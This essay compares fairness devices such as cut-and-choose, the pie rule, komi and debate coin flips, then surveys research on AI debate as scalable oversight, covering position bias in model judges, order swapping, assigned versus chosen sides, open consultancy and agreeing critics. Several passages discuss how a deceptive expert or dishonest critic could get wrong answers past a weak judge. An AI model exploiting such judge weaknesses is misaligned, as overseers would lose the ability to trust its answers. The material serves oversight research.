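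A cutter trying to do better than the guarantee will usually name a price other than half its own value. *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2024) gives an example in which each partner privately values the company at a random amount between 0 and 1. The best price for a cutter who values the company at x is then x/4 + 1/8. A cutter with a value of 0.9 names 0.35 instead of the safe 0.45, because the other partner probably values the company less and will sell. But if the other partner values it at 0.8, that partner will buy at 0.35. The company then goes to the partner who values it less, and the cutter gets 0.35 instead of the guaranteed 0.45.

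Mistakes like this waste 6.25% of what the partners could gain from an efficient break-up. A more serious problem is that, averaged over all possible values, these strategies give the cutter about 0.27 and the chooser about 0.39, although the partners had equal claims. The partner who starts the break-up has to name the price, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Van Essen and Wooders cite a laboratory experiment by Brown and Van Essen in which people paid significant waiting costs to avoid being the cutter.

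Choosing the cutter by lot removes the reason to wait. Before the draw, each partner can expect the average of the two payoffs, about 0.328. But the cutter knows their role when they name a price, so they shade it just as they would without the draw, and the company still sometimes goes to the partner who values it less.

Van Essen and Wooders solve this by having both partners name a price before a coin flip decides whose price applies. Whoever named the higher price buys. In the same example, a partner who values the company at x does best to name x/3 + 1/12. The partner with a value of 0.9 names 0.383, the partner with a value of 0.8 names 0.35, and the company goes to the first of them however the coin lands. Both partners use the same formula, and it rises with value, so the partner who values the company more always gets it. Each partner now expects 1/3, compared with 0.328 when the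 draw comes first. In this example, the coin flip provides most of the benefit by making the partners' prospects equal, and naming prices before the flip recovers the small remaining loss.

A lottery can give people equal chances and still produce a very unequal result. Babaioff and Frosh imagine dividing 101 identical items between two people. Giving all of them to the winner of a coin flip is fair in expectation, but the result is needlessly unfair because each person could have received 50 and flipped a coin for the last one. Choosing the cutter by lot is much safer than flipping for the whole cake, because the person who draws the worse role can still secure half.

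There is also a symmetric procedure for cakes, in which each party marks the midpoint by its own valuation, someone cuts between the marks, and each party receives the piece containing its own mark. In the chocolate example, the marks are at 0.2 and 0.5. A cut halfway between them, at 0.35, gives one party 87.5% of the chocolate and the other 65% of the length, so both get more than half of what they value. The procedure works well when both parties mark honestly, but equal roles do not protect a party from an opponent who knows more. If the party who values length knows where the other will mark, it can put its own mark at 0.21, move the cut to 0.205, and again keep almost 80% of the length.

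### The pie rule and perfect play

The pie rule applies cut-and-choose to a contest. Two people who like different parts of a cake can each get what they consider more than half, but two players cannot both win more than half the time. If an opening gives the side that made it a 60% chance of winning, the other side has 40%, and a chooser who knows this takes the side with 60%. Against such a chooser, the cutter can do no better than an opening that gives both sides 50%, and the guarantee of half depends on such an opening existing.

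With perfect players, Hex has no balanced opening, because the game cannot end in a draw and one player must always have a winning strategy. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) sets out John Nash's proof that, without the pie rule, this is the first player. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy. If the strategy ever called for the cell that the stone already occupies, the first player could place another stone anywhere and carry on. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win as well. The players cannot both win, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player. The proof shows that this strategy exists but does not identify any of its moves.

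By the same reasoning, the second player wins under the pie rule if both players play perfectly. After any opening stone, one side has a winning strategy, and the second player can choose that side.

The rule is useful because human players cannot calculate who is winning. Researchers have worked out every winning opening on boards up to 9×9, so a second player with a complete solution could win every game there. People usually play on 11×11 boards or larger, where an opening can seem nearly even to both players.

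Finding such an opening takes knowledge. The strategy guide on mseymour.ca estimates, cell by cell, which openings an opponent should take over. It rates the edge cell a5 as strong enough that the opponent should probably swap. It rates the neighbouring a6 as playable for the first player, though the writer would still swap it. A first player who cannot tell such openings apart will often give the opponent the better side.

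The pie rule thus reduces the advantage of a role and rewards skill at judging openings instead. Gomoku, in which players try to line up five stones, extends the pie rule with an opening rule called Swap2. One player places two black stones and one white. The other can take either colour, or add one more stone of each colour and let the first player choose. According to WUZIQI (2026), an anonymous blog about the game, the advantage passes to whichever player reads the position more deeply. Designing an attractive attacking formation doesn't help a player if the opponent takes it over.

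Some computer experiments support the idea that choosing an opening is a separate skill. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) compares how several rules for choosing the first move affect the depth of two board games, NoGo and Y. Depth here is roughly the number of distinct levels of playing strength in a game. In Y, a connection game related to Hex, the pie rule increased depth more than any other rule tested. In NoGo, depth was significantly greater when the computer players had to choose the first move themselves than when the choice was assumed to be perfect. The difference would have been small if choosing an opening were trivial.

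### Paying the second player in points

Go players use a finer adjustment called *komi*, the points White receives for moving second. They can set its size by a pie rule, in which one player names the number of points and the other chooses a colour. If the number is too high, the chooser takes White and collects the points, and if it is too low, the chooser takes Black and moves first. The player who names the number is therefore safest naming a fair one. This method requires no records of earlier games.

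In tournaments, the organisers usually fix *komi* in advance. This works if there are enough game records to estimate the advantage of moving first, and if that estimate suits the players. The right number can differ between beginners and professionals because they don't use the first move equally well. Two players who set the number themselves can fit it to their own game, but whoever judges it less accurately is then at a disadvantage.

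It is hard to say how much closer these rules bring real games to even, because win rates for similar players before and after a rule was introduced are scarce. The experiments with NoGo and Y measured depth, and a deeper game is not necessarily more balanced. For Hex, theory and the advice of experienced players both give reasons why the swap should help, but they don't include the second player's win rate with the swap in use.

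### The coin flip in Public Forum debate

In Public Forum, an American high-school debate format for teams of two, a coin flip before every round decides which team chooses first. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), the winning team can choose either its side, for or against the motion, or its speaking position, first or last. The losing team makes the other choice. Football has a similar toss, in which one team picks an end or the kick-off and the other gets what remains.

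The rules fix the options in advance, so neither team acts as the cutter. The loser of the coin flip is compensated with the remaining choice, but that choice is worth only as much as the second-best advantage on offer. Suppose that arguing for the motion adds 4 percentage points to a team's chance of winning the debate and speaking last adds 6. If the winner of the flip chooses to speak last and the loser chooses to argue for the motion, the flip winner's chance of winning the debate is 50 + 6 − 4 = 52%. It would be 60% if the same team could take both advantages. On a perfectly balanced motion, the choice of side is worth nothing, so the winner of the flip has a 56% chance.

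Many debaters believe it is better to choose to speak last. Caspar Arbeeny of Case Western Reserve University advises teams to do so almost every time, partly because the second team has more time to prepare. While its first speaker reads the team's case, its second speaker can write replies to the case the opponents have just presented. In Rostrum's *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (2012), the debate coach Aarron Schurevich calls the common belief about speaking last only about half true. The first team's second speaker has four minutes to attack a case that took four minutes to present. The second team's second speaker also has four minutes, but must answer both the opposing case and the attack on their own team's case, which together took eight minutes to present.

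Schurevich adds that the first team has this advantage only if judges expect the second team to answer everything. If judges let the second team ignore the attack, it still has the last word, with no disadvantage to offset it. The balance between the two positions therefore depends on whether judges usually expect those answers, which can't be ensured by flipping a coin.

Win rates by speaking position would show how large the advantage is, but nobody appears to have published any for Public Forum. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reports that Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer have assembled twelve years of results from college Lincoln-Douglas debate to test for a bias towards either side. Those results cannot show what a coin flip does in Public Forum, where teams choose their positions. Even complete Public Forum records would need adjusting for team strength, because strong teams might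 prefer to speak last and win for other reasons.

Other formats compensate through the length of the speeches. In the Association's high-school version of Lincoln-Douglas, the side arguing for the motion speaks both first and last. Its opponent has a six-minute rebuttal, while the motion side's speech just before it lasts four minutes. Both sides speak for 13 minutes in total, so one side gets the last word and the other gets a longer uninterrupted reply. Like a fixed *komi*, this is fair only if whoever set the speech lengths judged the trade correctly. The Association also has each debater argue both sides over a tournament. The WIAA, a state body for school activities, has teams in several formats switch sides if they meet again in the elimination rounds, but always uses a coin flip for Public Forum.

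### What a device needs

Cut-and-choose and the pie rule depend on both parties being able to play either role. In Hex this is easy, because the two colours have equivalent goals and moves. In a Texas shootout, one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it, but a chooser without the money to buy can only sell. If the first partner knows this, they can name a very low price without risking having to sell at it. The chooser formally still has both options, but the first partner no longer has a reason to name a fair price. The same problem arises in a contest if one player has trained for only one role.

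The terms must also be finely adjustable. A cake can be cut anywhere, and *komi* can change a point at a time. But suppose a game has only two possible openings, one giving the opener a 30% chance of winning and the other 62%. The chooser would keep the other side after the first and swap after the second, so the cutter does best with the second, which leaves a 38% chance. The worst case is a single object that nobody can split, which is why partners add money and why Babaioff and Frosh use lotteries. Even when many indivisible goods can be divided roughly equally, finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning that no known method always solves large cases quickly.

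Finally, the cutter has to judge the odds about as well as the chooser does. Suppose a cutter offers an opening that it believes is even but that actually gives the opener a 60% chance of winning. A chooser who sees the error takes the opening and wins 60% of the time. A chooser who cannot tell which side is better and picks at random gets the better side half the time, so each player wins 50% on average, the same as if a coin flip had assigned the sides. A cutter who knows more than the chooser can exploit the rule. If an opening looks weak but wins 60% of games for a player who has studied it, the chooser will decline it, and the cutter will keep the advantage that the pie rule was supposed to remove.

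## What does swapping sides cancel, and what does it leave?

An overseer can even out positions by randomizing them or by repeating the debate with them swapped. This is easier for the participants than the pie rule because nobody has to judge which side is better. There are three ways to do it, which differ in the resources they require and the biases they can address.

The easiest method is to flip a coin once per debate to decide who speaks first or whose argument the judge sees first, but the full bias from the assigned positions still affects each verdict.

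Judging the same transcript in both display orders requires a second judgment, which for a model judge means one more call. A human would remember the first reading, so the second judgment usually requires a second person. Swapping the order can cancel any preference for a position on the page or for a label such as "A", but not an advantage in the speeches themselves, which are the same in both orders.

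Rerunning the debate with sides exchanged requires a second debate as well as a second judgment. It can cancel the advantages of having the last word and of speaking first, which gives a debater the chance to set the framework. If the debaters are different models, it can also cancel a difference in skill. Suppose the stronger model speaks first in both runs, defending the correct answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. The correct answer is then defended once by each debater and once from each position, so the two runs balance both advantages. Finding out which advantage mattered, however, requires all four combinations of debater and position. The debaters also write new arguments in a rerun, so the verdicts may differ for reasons unrelated to position.

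### Which debates can be reordered

*Debatrix* (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of parliamentary debates between four teams, two of which speak in the opening half and two in the closing half. GPT-4 always picked a team from the closing half, usually the one that spoke last. The paper suggests that the last speaker seems more convincing because it can refute the others without facing a reply.

Reversing the order of speeches in the transcript wouldn't remove the last speaker's advantage. That speaker wrote its speech knowing what everyone else had said, and its replies to them remain in the speech wherever it appears.

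Simultaneous speeches avoid this problem. An experimenter can swap the two speeches within a round and keep the rounds in order, so every reply still comes after the claim it answers. Carro and colleagues did this in their 2026 experiment with human and model judges, turning 100 pairs of true and false statements into 200 debates. However, neither debater can answer the other's final speech.

### An illustration in numbers

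A small invented model shows what each procedure can recover. It measures advantages in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Log-odds of x mean a 1/(1 + e^−x) chance of winning, so log-odds of 0 mean an even chance.

Let τ be the truth advantage and β the advantage of the slot that the judge favours. The log-odds that the judge picks the truth are τ + β when the true side has the favoured slot and τ − β when it doesn't. With τ = 0.5 and β = 1, these are 1.5 and −0.5, or probabilities of 0.82 and 0.38.

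If a coin flip assigns the slots, the judge picks the truth with the average of the two probabilities, 0.60, compared with 0.62 for a judge with no position bias. Randomising makes the contest even but doesn't restore the lost accuracy, because the bad slot lowers the truth's chances by more than the good slot raises them. The loss grows with the bias. At β = 3, the probabilities are 0.97 in the good slot and 0.08 in the bad one, which average only 0.52.

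These values are plausible. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates without special tactics, human judges were right 75% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 32% of the time when that debater spoke second. These rates correspond to τ ≈ 0.17 and β ≈ 0.93.

Suppose the overseer has the transcript judged in both orders and counts a verdict only if both judgments agree. If the judgments are independent, both are right with probability 0.82 × 0.38 = 0.31 and both are wrong with probability 0.18 × 0.62 = 0.11. The other 58% stay undecided. Among the decided cases, the judge is right 73% of the time.

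An unbiased judge asked twice would also be right in 73% of the cases where its two verdicts agreed. The odds of two right verdicts against two wrong ones are e^(τ+β) × e^(τ−β) = e^(2τ), so the bias β cancels. Bias instead makes the two verdicts disagree more often, which leaves more cases undecided.

| Procedure | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judge, one verdict, random order | 60% | 40% | 0% |
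| Biased judge, both orders must agree | 31% | 11% | 58% |
| Unbiased judge, one verdict | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Unbiased judge, two verdicts must agree | 39% | 14% | 47% |

If the overseer settles the undecided cases by tossing a coin, overall accuracy returns to 60%. The second judgment only shows which verdicts the overseer can trust more. It is worth making if the overseer has a better way to settle the undecided cases, such as ordering a longer debate or finding a better judge.

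Independence is a generous assumption, since a model that misreads an argument in one order will probably misread it in the other. At the opposite extreme, the judge forms the same impression of the arguments both times and only the slot changes. Then 44% of cases stay undecided and the judge is right in 67% of the rest. It decides more cases than it would under independence, but less reliably.

If the judge reports how strongly it prefers one side, the overseer can average the log-odds from the two orders. These are τ + β and τ − β, so their average is τ, and the bias cancels before anyone has to pick a winner. When the impression is the same in both orders, averaging restores the full 62% and leaves no comparison undecided. This works only if the slot adds the same amount to every comparison.

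Statisticians have used terms like β since at least 1977, when Davidson and Beaver added one to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into ratings (cited in *DIAL*, 2026). *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a similar term, though not necessarily on the scale used here, for three models that compared pairs of summaries in both orders. A negative value means the model preferred the summary shown second. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those times it chose the second.

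Leaving the term out makes a biased judge look undiscerning. In the illustration, the biased judge's 60% is what an unbiased judge with τ = 0.4 would score. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that picked the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. An analysis that ignored position ranked this judge 17th of 18 for sensitivity to quality. An overseer who dropped such a judge might lose one that could tell good answers from bad after a correction for position.

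### How often the verdict follows the slot

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 model judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, each judge had to choose between two answers, shown in both orders. The judges, mostly models from 2023 and 2024, chose the same winner both times in 57% to 82% of pairs.

Shi and colleagues also repeated some prompts unchanged, and the most capable judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time, so most of their flips came from the order, not chance. GPT-4's bias changed direction between benchmarks, leaning very slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks.

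Judges were most consistent when one answer was much better than the other. The illustration would lead us to expect this, since a slot can only tip a comparison that is already fairly close. But part of the pattern comes from how Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap. They estimated it from the judges' own verdicts and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, so when a judge flips often, the two answers look evenly matched.

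Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured similarity separately. Four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles at a fixed length, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. When the judges had to pick a winner, they changed their choice after the order was swapped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. These pairs were barely more alike in wording or structure than the others. Two summaries can be worded alike and still differ in quality, so judges may still change their choice more often when summaries are close in quality. But similarity in wording or structure doesn't give an overseer an easy way to find these pairs without running the swap.

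The layout of the prompt largely determined which slot the judge favoured. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot on 1%. When the article came after them, it chose the first slot in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. An overseer therefore can't measure a judge's bias once and keep subtracting it, because a new prompt may reverse the bias.

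Asking a judge the same question again in the same order won't reveal position bias either. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts more consistently than any other judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but was also among the most position-biased.

Soumik (2026) calls position bias negligible in five judges, three of them newer than any that Shi and colleagues tested. The two studies are separate but share the main title *Judging the Judges*. Soumik showed each judge two identical answers and allowed ties, and the net preference for either slot was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is an easy test to pass, because a judge can see that two identical texts are tied. Zarei and colleagues' judges had to choose between different texts of similar quality, which is closer to a hard debate.

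Soumik also tested a rule that counts a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise records a tie. On MT-Bench, where the human labels include some ties, agreement with those labels rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik therefore advises against swapping for adversarial or high-stakes evaluation.

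That advice depends on how the scoring treats ties. A tie counts as an error whenever the label names a winner, and on LLMBar the label always does. Under this scoring, the biased judge in the illustration would fall from 60% to 31%, even though the verdicts it did reach had become more reliable. Soumik's advice is sound if an undecided case is as bad as a wrong one, but an overseer who can send undecided cases to a better judge loses much less.

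Better judging also leaves fewer ties. Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 score the answers against a rubric and reason step by step before each of the two verdicts. The share of ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and the model's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.8% with swapping alone to 69.5%.

### Asking the judge to ignore position

Telling the judge to avoid position bias, a simpler remedy than swapping sides, may increase the bias. In tests reported in Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an article for the Collective Intelligence Project, models chose the second of two options about 61% of the time. When the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias raised the preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. The instruction had different effects with other labels. The article gives summary figures without error margins, but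 they are reason enough to test such an instruction before relying on it.

Letting the judge declare a tie is also an unreliable fix. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to a plain comparison, judges' verdicts differed between the two orders more often in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout, partly because judges declared a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. The option also changed how DeepSeek-V3.1 chose between the summaries. It declared at most one tie in 1,200 pairs, yet with the article first, the share of pairs on which its verdicts differed between orders rose from 53% to 70%.

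The "equal" option worked better when the judges compared the summaries on one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis first. Their verdicts then differed between the two orders 44% to 65% less often than in criterion-by-criterion judging with neither the option nor the analysis. But the judges named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and in half to two thirds they said "equal" both times. That can be the correct verdict on two summaries, but in a debate between a right and a wrong answer, a judge that says "equal" both times hasn't decided which is right.

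Having a second model challenge the judge's verdict can make the verdict depend more on the order of the answers. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a critic model respond to a judge's verdict and then let the judge revise it. One judge initially reached the same result in both orders on 77% of MT-Bench pairs. After one round of discussion, the figure was between 59% and 75%, depending on the critic, and two more rounds recovered little of the loss.

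### Preferences that follow the answer

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue over a question about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. The model judges sometimes chose the answer in position A even after the two answers had swapped places, so Khan and colleagues averaged the model judgments over both orders.

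The model judges also preferred longer arguments and gave too much credit to quotations that nobody had checked against the story. Swapping fixed neither bias, because an argument has the same length and the same quotations in either slot. Khan and colleagues instead imposed strict word limits and changed the judge's instructions about quotations. They didn't need to correct for judges preferring their own model's writing, because the same model wrote both sides.

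A judge's prior belief is another bias that depends on the answer. In the illustration, it adds π to the log-odds if the judge already leans towards the truth and subtracts π if the judge leans the other way. This term is the same in both orders, so swapping cancels β but not π.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 study gives an idea of its size. They collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments, first asking each participant about a general belief, such as whether humans have ever built supersonic aircraft. Among the 92 people who each read one debate and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It rose from 61.7% to 70.2% for the 47 who started with the right general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% for the 45 who started with the wrong one.

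Debate helped the misinformed group more, but that group still finished below half and 26 points behind the other. Treating the two final figures as τ + π and τ − π gives τ ≈ 0.32 and π ≈ 0.54, so prior belief still had a larger effect than being right. The groups were small, and the improvement was statistically significant only when Carro and colleagues combined them. Each person also saw only one display order, so the swap balanced the effect of order across the sample but did not cancel it for any individual judge.

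The model judges were less consistent. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved after reading the debates and Claude Sonnet 4 got somewhat worse. When a prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so in both cases the debate strengthened the belief it started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% despite being given a false belief. The prompts told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it for good reasons, so these differences may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

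To correct for a judge's prior beliefs, the overseer has to use different judges. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. These votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Groups in which most members started with the wrong general belief were right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% for the other groups. Voting can cancel mistakes that differ between judges, but not a mistake that most of them share.

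Panels of models showed a similar pattern. After discussing the debate, panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it's unclear from this study whether the models or the personalities made the difference.

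A judge can favour a side for its role in the debate rather than for the particular belief it defends. In the 2024 study of debate.org, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 still favoured the side supporting the motion after they had removed the effects of position and labels. Restating the motion in the negative and debating it again could address this preference, because supporters of the old motion would become opponents of the new one.

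### Tactics open to either side

Swapping sides also leaves a judge's preferences about length and formatting in place, because these features stay with the text when its position changes. In Zarei and colleagues' comparisons, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs before they enforced a length limit and 57% after. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, and judging in both orders changed that preference by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

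Rerunning the debate with the answers exchanged does more. If only one debater pads its arguments, each answer is defended once by that debater, so padding no longer favours either answer on average. But like assigning the slots by coin flip, this evens the contest without restoring the accuracy lost to padding. In the illustration, a tactic that shifts the judge by 1 in log-odds would lower an otherwise unbiased judge's accuracy from 62% to 60%.

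If both debaters pad their arguments, the effects cancel out within every debate, so swapping sides corrects nothing. The judge may still be less accurate, because under a word limit padding takes the place of evidence. Suppose this cuts the truth advantage, τ, from 0.5 to 0.2. With no position bias, the judge is then right 55% of the time in either order. Only a test on questions with known answers would show that the truth advantage had shrunk.

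## Should a debater be given its side or choose it?

Rerunning a debate with the answers swapped requires a model to defend an answer it may believe is false. Many debate experiments assign sides from the start, so each model defends a wrong answer about half the time. Under open choice, one model picks its answer and its opponent defends the other.

A model that picks its side is like the chooser in cut-and-choose, except that no cutter has made the two answers equally attractive, and an overseer wouldn't want one to. If correct answers are easier to defend, a model that chooses the side it is more likely to win with will choose the correct one, so its choice gives the overseer evidence about which answer is correct before the debate begins.

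Assigning sides tests how well a judge copes when the AI is wrong or dishonest, because half of the arguments the judge hears are for wrong answers. With open choice, the model argues for the answer it prefers, as it would in ordinary use. The same judge can have very different accuracy in the two setups. A judge who always believes the lone AI in a consultancy, as in the OpenTrust example, is right half the time when sides are assigned, but is right as often as the AI is when the AI chooses its side.

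### Results with assigned sides

Kenton and colleagues compared the two designs in their 2024 study of weak judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, each question with one right and one wrong answer. In three datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, with nothing hidden from the judge, and the ninth combined text with images.

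When sides were assigned, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on all three kinds of task. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had already shown this for stories hidden from the judge. Accuracy there was 10 percentage points higher after debate with human judges and 22 points higher with model judges.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer and nobody contradicts them. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test. When there was a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate. On the questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and reduced the accuracy of Gemma 7B and of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

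Assigning sides works as a test of dishonesty only if models argue for falsehoods as hard as they can. Kenton and colleagues warn that their debaters' training in honesty may have held back the one defending the wrong answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that some models refuse to defend wrong positions at all. If a debater is reluctant to lie, the judge will seem more accurate than it would against a model that wanted to deceive it.

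### Results when the model chooses

To study open choice, Kenton and colleagues reused their transcripts. They kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In each debate, they called the debater arguing for the model's direct answer the protagonist. That direct answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images.

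Judges in open consultancy were about as convinced when the consultant had picked the wrong answer as when it had picked the right one. In open debate, they rejected wrong picks much more often, but they also rejected right picks somewhat more often. Overall, judges were not more accurate in open debate. On questions with a hidden article, they were more accurate in open consultancy, and on the other questions the weaker judges were too.

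Kenton and colleagues originally reported lower accuracy for open consultancy. After Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned the figures in a comment, the team found that it had selected transcripts by the judge's answer instead of the consultant's. It published corrected results in July 2024.

An invented example shows why a judge's accuracy alone can mislead here. Suppose the model picks the correct answer 84% of the time. A consultancy judge who accepts 90% of its picks, right or wrong, is correct in 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 77% of cases. A debate judge who accepts 80% of right picks and 50% of wrong ones is correct in 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 75%. The consultancy judge is slightly more accurate, but using its verdicts as training rewards would reward wrong answers as often as right ones. The debate judge's verdicts would reward right answers more often, giving the model an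 incentive to answer correctly.

Because the study reused transcripts, its models also never picked a side in order to win. They argued for the answer they would have given anyway, so the study shows what happens when a sincere model is mistaken. A strategic model might pick the side the judge already leans toward, as many models did when Carro and colleagues described the judge's leanings to them.

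Open debate, in which the protagonist chooses its side, doesn't reduce the amount of arguing for falsehoods, because whenever two debaters must defend opposite answers, one of them defends a wrong one. Each debater does this half the time when sides are assigned, while the protagonist's opponent usually does it when the protagonist chooses. In self-play, the same model plays both debaters, so it gets as much practice arguing for falsehoods either way.

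### The case for letting the model choose

Roger argued for choice in March 2024, in *Open consultancy*. During training, an expert model picks an answer, argues for it, and gets a higher reward the more convincing the judge finds the argument. After training, the overseer accepts whichever answer the expert picks.

Suppose an expert knows how convincing its best argument for each answer would be and has learned to maximise its reward. If it can choose its side, it picks the correct answer whenever the argument for that answer would be more convincing, even if it would prefer to deceive. The judge's task is harder when the expert is assigned a side, because the judge hears only one argument and has to know how convincing an argument for the correct answer would be on that question.

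Suppose c⁺ and c⁻ are 0.6 and 0.5 on one question, and 0.9 and 0.8 on another. An expert that chooses its side will pick the correct answer both times. A judge that accepts any argument above 0.55 gets the first question right whichever side it hears, but on the second it would accept the wrong answer too.

Roger argues that open consultancy can beat debate when the expert can't predict the judge well. Suppose an argument's convincingness varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0.1 for correct answers and −0.1 for wrong ones. A debate judge who picks the more convincing of two arguments, one for each answer, is right only about 56% of the time. An expert that knows the averages but can't predict the random part picks the correct answer every time.

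Choosing a side also lets an expert work out the answer in front of the judge. Roger's example is a mathematical claim that can only be settled by a long calculation. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to show the calculation, because half the time it will support the opponent. An expert that chooses its side can finish the calculation first and then argue for the result.

Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy with a trained expert would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the hidden-story questions, and a 50% chance that it would do so on a set of very hard science questions. Kenton and colleagues' study doesn't test these predictions because it didn't train the consultants.

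Akbir Khan, who had worked on the hidden-story debates, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the format. A model can argue plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge who sees only one of these arguments might accept it. In a debate, the judge can accept only one, and each debater can attack the other's reasoning. Roger's calculation assumes that the correct answer is easier to argue for even without an opponent. If it isn't, a deceptive expert who chooses its side can pick the wrong answer every time, while a coin flip would assign it only half the time.

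Roger accepts this exception but replies that an overseer who knew a question was of this kind should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. That advice is of little use to an overseer who can't recognize such questions, and they are likely to be the ones on which the overseer most needs help.

Open choice also makes it harder to train the judge. An expert's chosen answers are usually right, so a judge trained on them will learn to approve everything, and the expert will then earn full marks for any answer. To avoid this, Roger wants the judge to score each argument as if the side had been assigned at random, which takes the scepticism that assigned sides would teach it. One of the researchers who had used the even split commented on the post that if overseers concentrate on cases where a mostly reliable model is wrong, the mix of right and wrong answers they see moves back towards half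 and half.

### A critic that may agree

A debate can avoid having an advocate for a false answer only if the second debater is allowed to agree with the first. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this setup in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution alone.

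The experiments covered 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles and used five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything when 60% of solutions are correct scores 60% on accuracy but 37.5% on macro-F1.

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings, although one of these gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Judges approved fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy and rejected about as many correct ones. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain in either of the pairings where the team tried it.

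Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings and debate failed in two of them. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge, or barely better.

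The judge must also check the critic's objections for itself. The judge gpt-oss-20B, from one of the failed pairings, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts it reached without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show which condition matters more or whether both reflect how capable the models are.

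Readers of the work objected that a critic who may agree is no longer an adversary, and that the procedure is closer to an elaborate grader than to a debate. Some results support these objections. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, and removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The judges seem to have benefited mainly from a better-informed second opinion.

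That is useful if the critic is honest. A dishonest critic can get a bad solution accepted just by agreeing with it, whereas in a zero-sum debate it would lose by agreeing. In reply, the researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial and described a possible reward scheme for training, in which both models lose if they agree on a wrong answer. To apply that penalty, someone has to know that the answer is wrong, which is what the overseer was trying to find out. The 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues also dropped assigned sides but kept the critic's reward opposed to the generator's.

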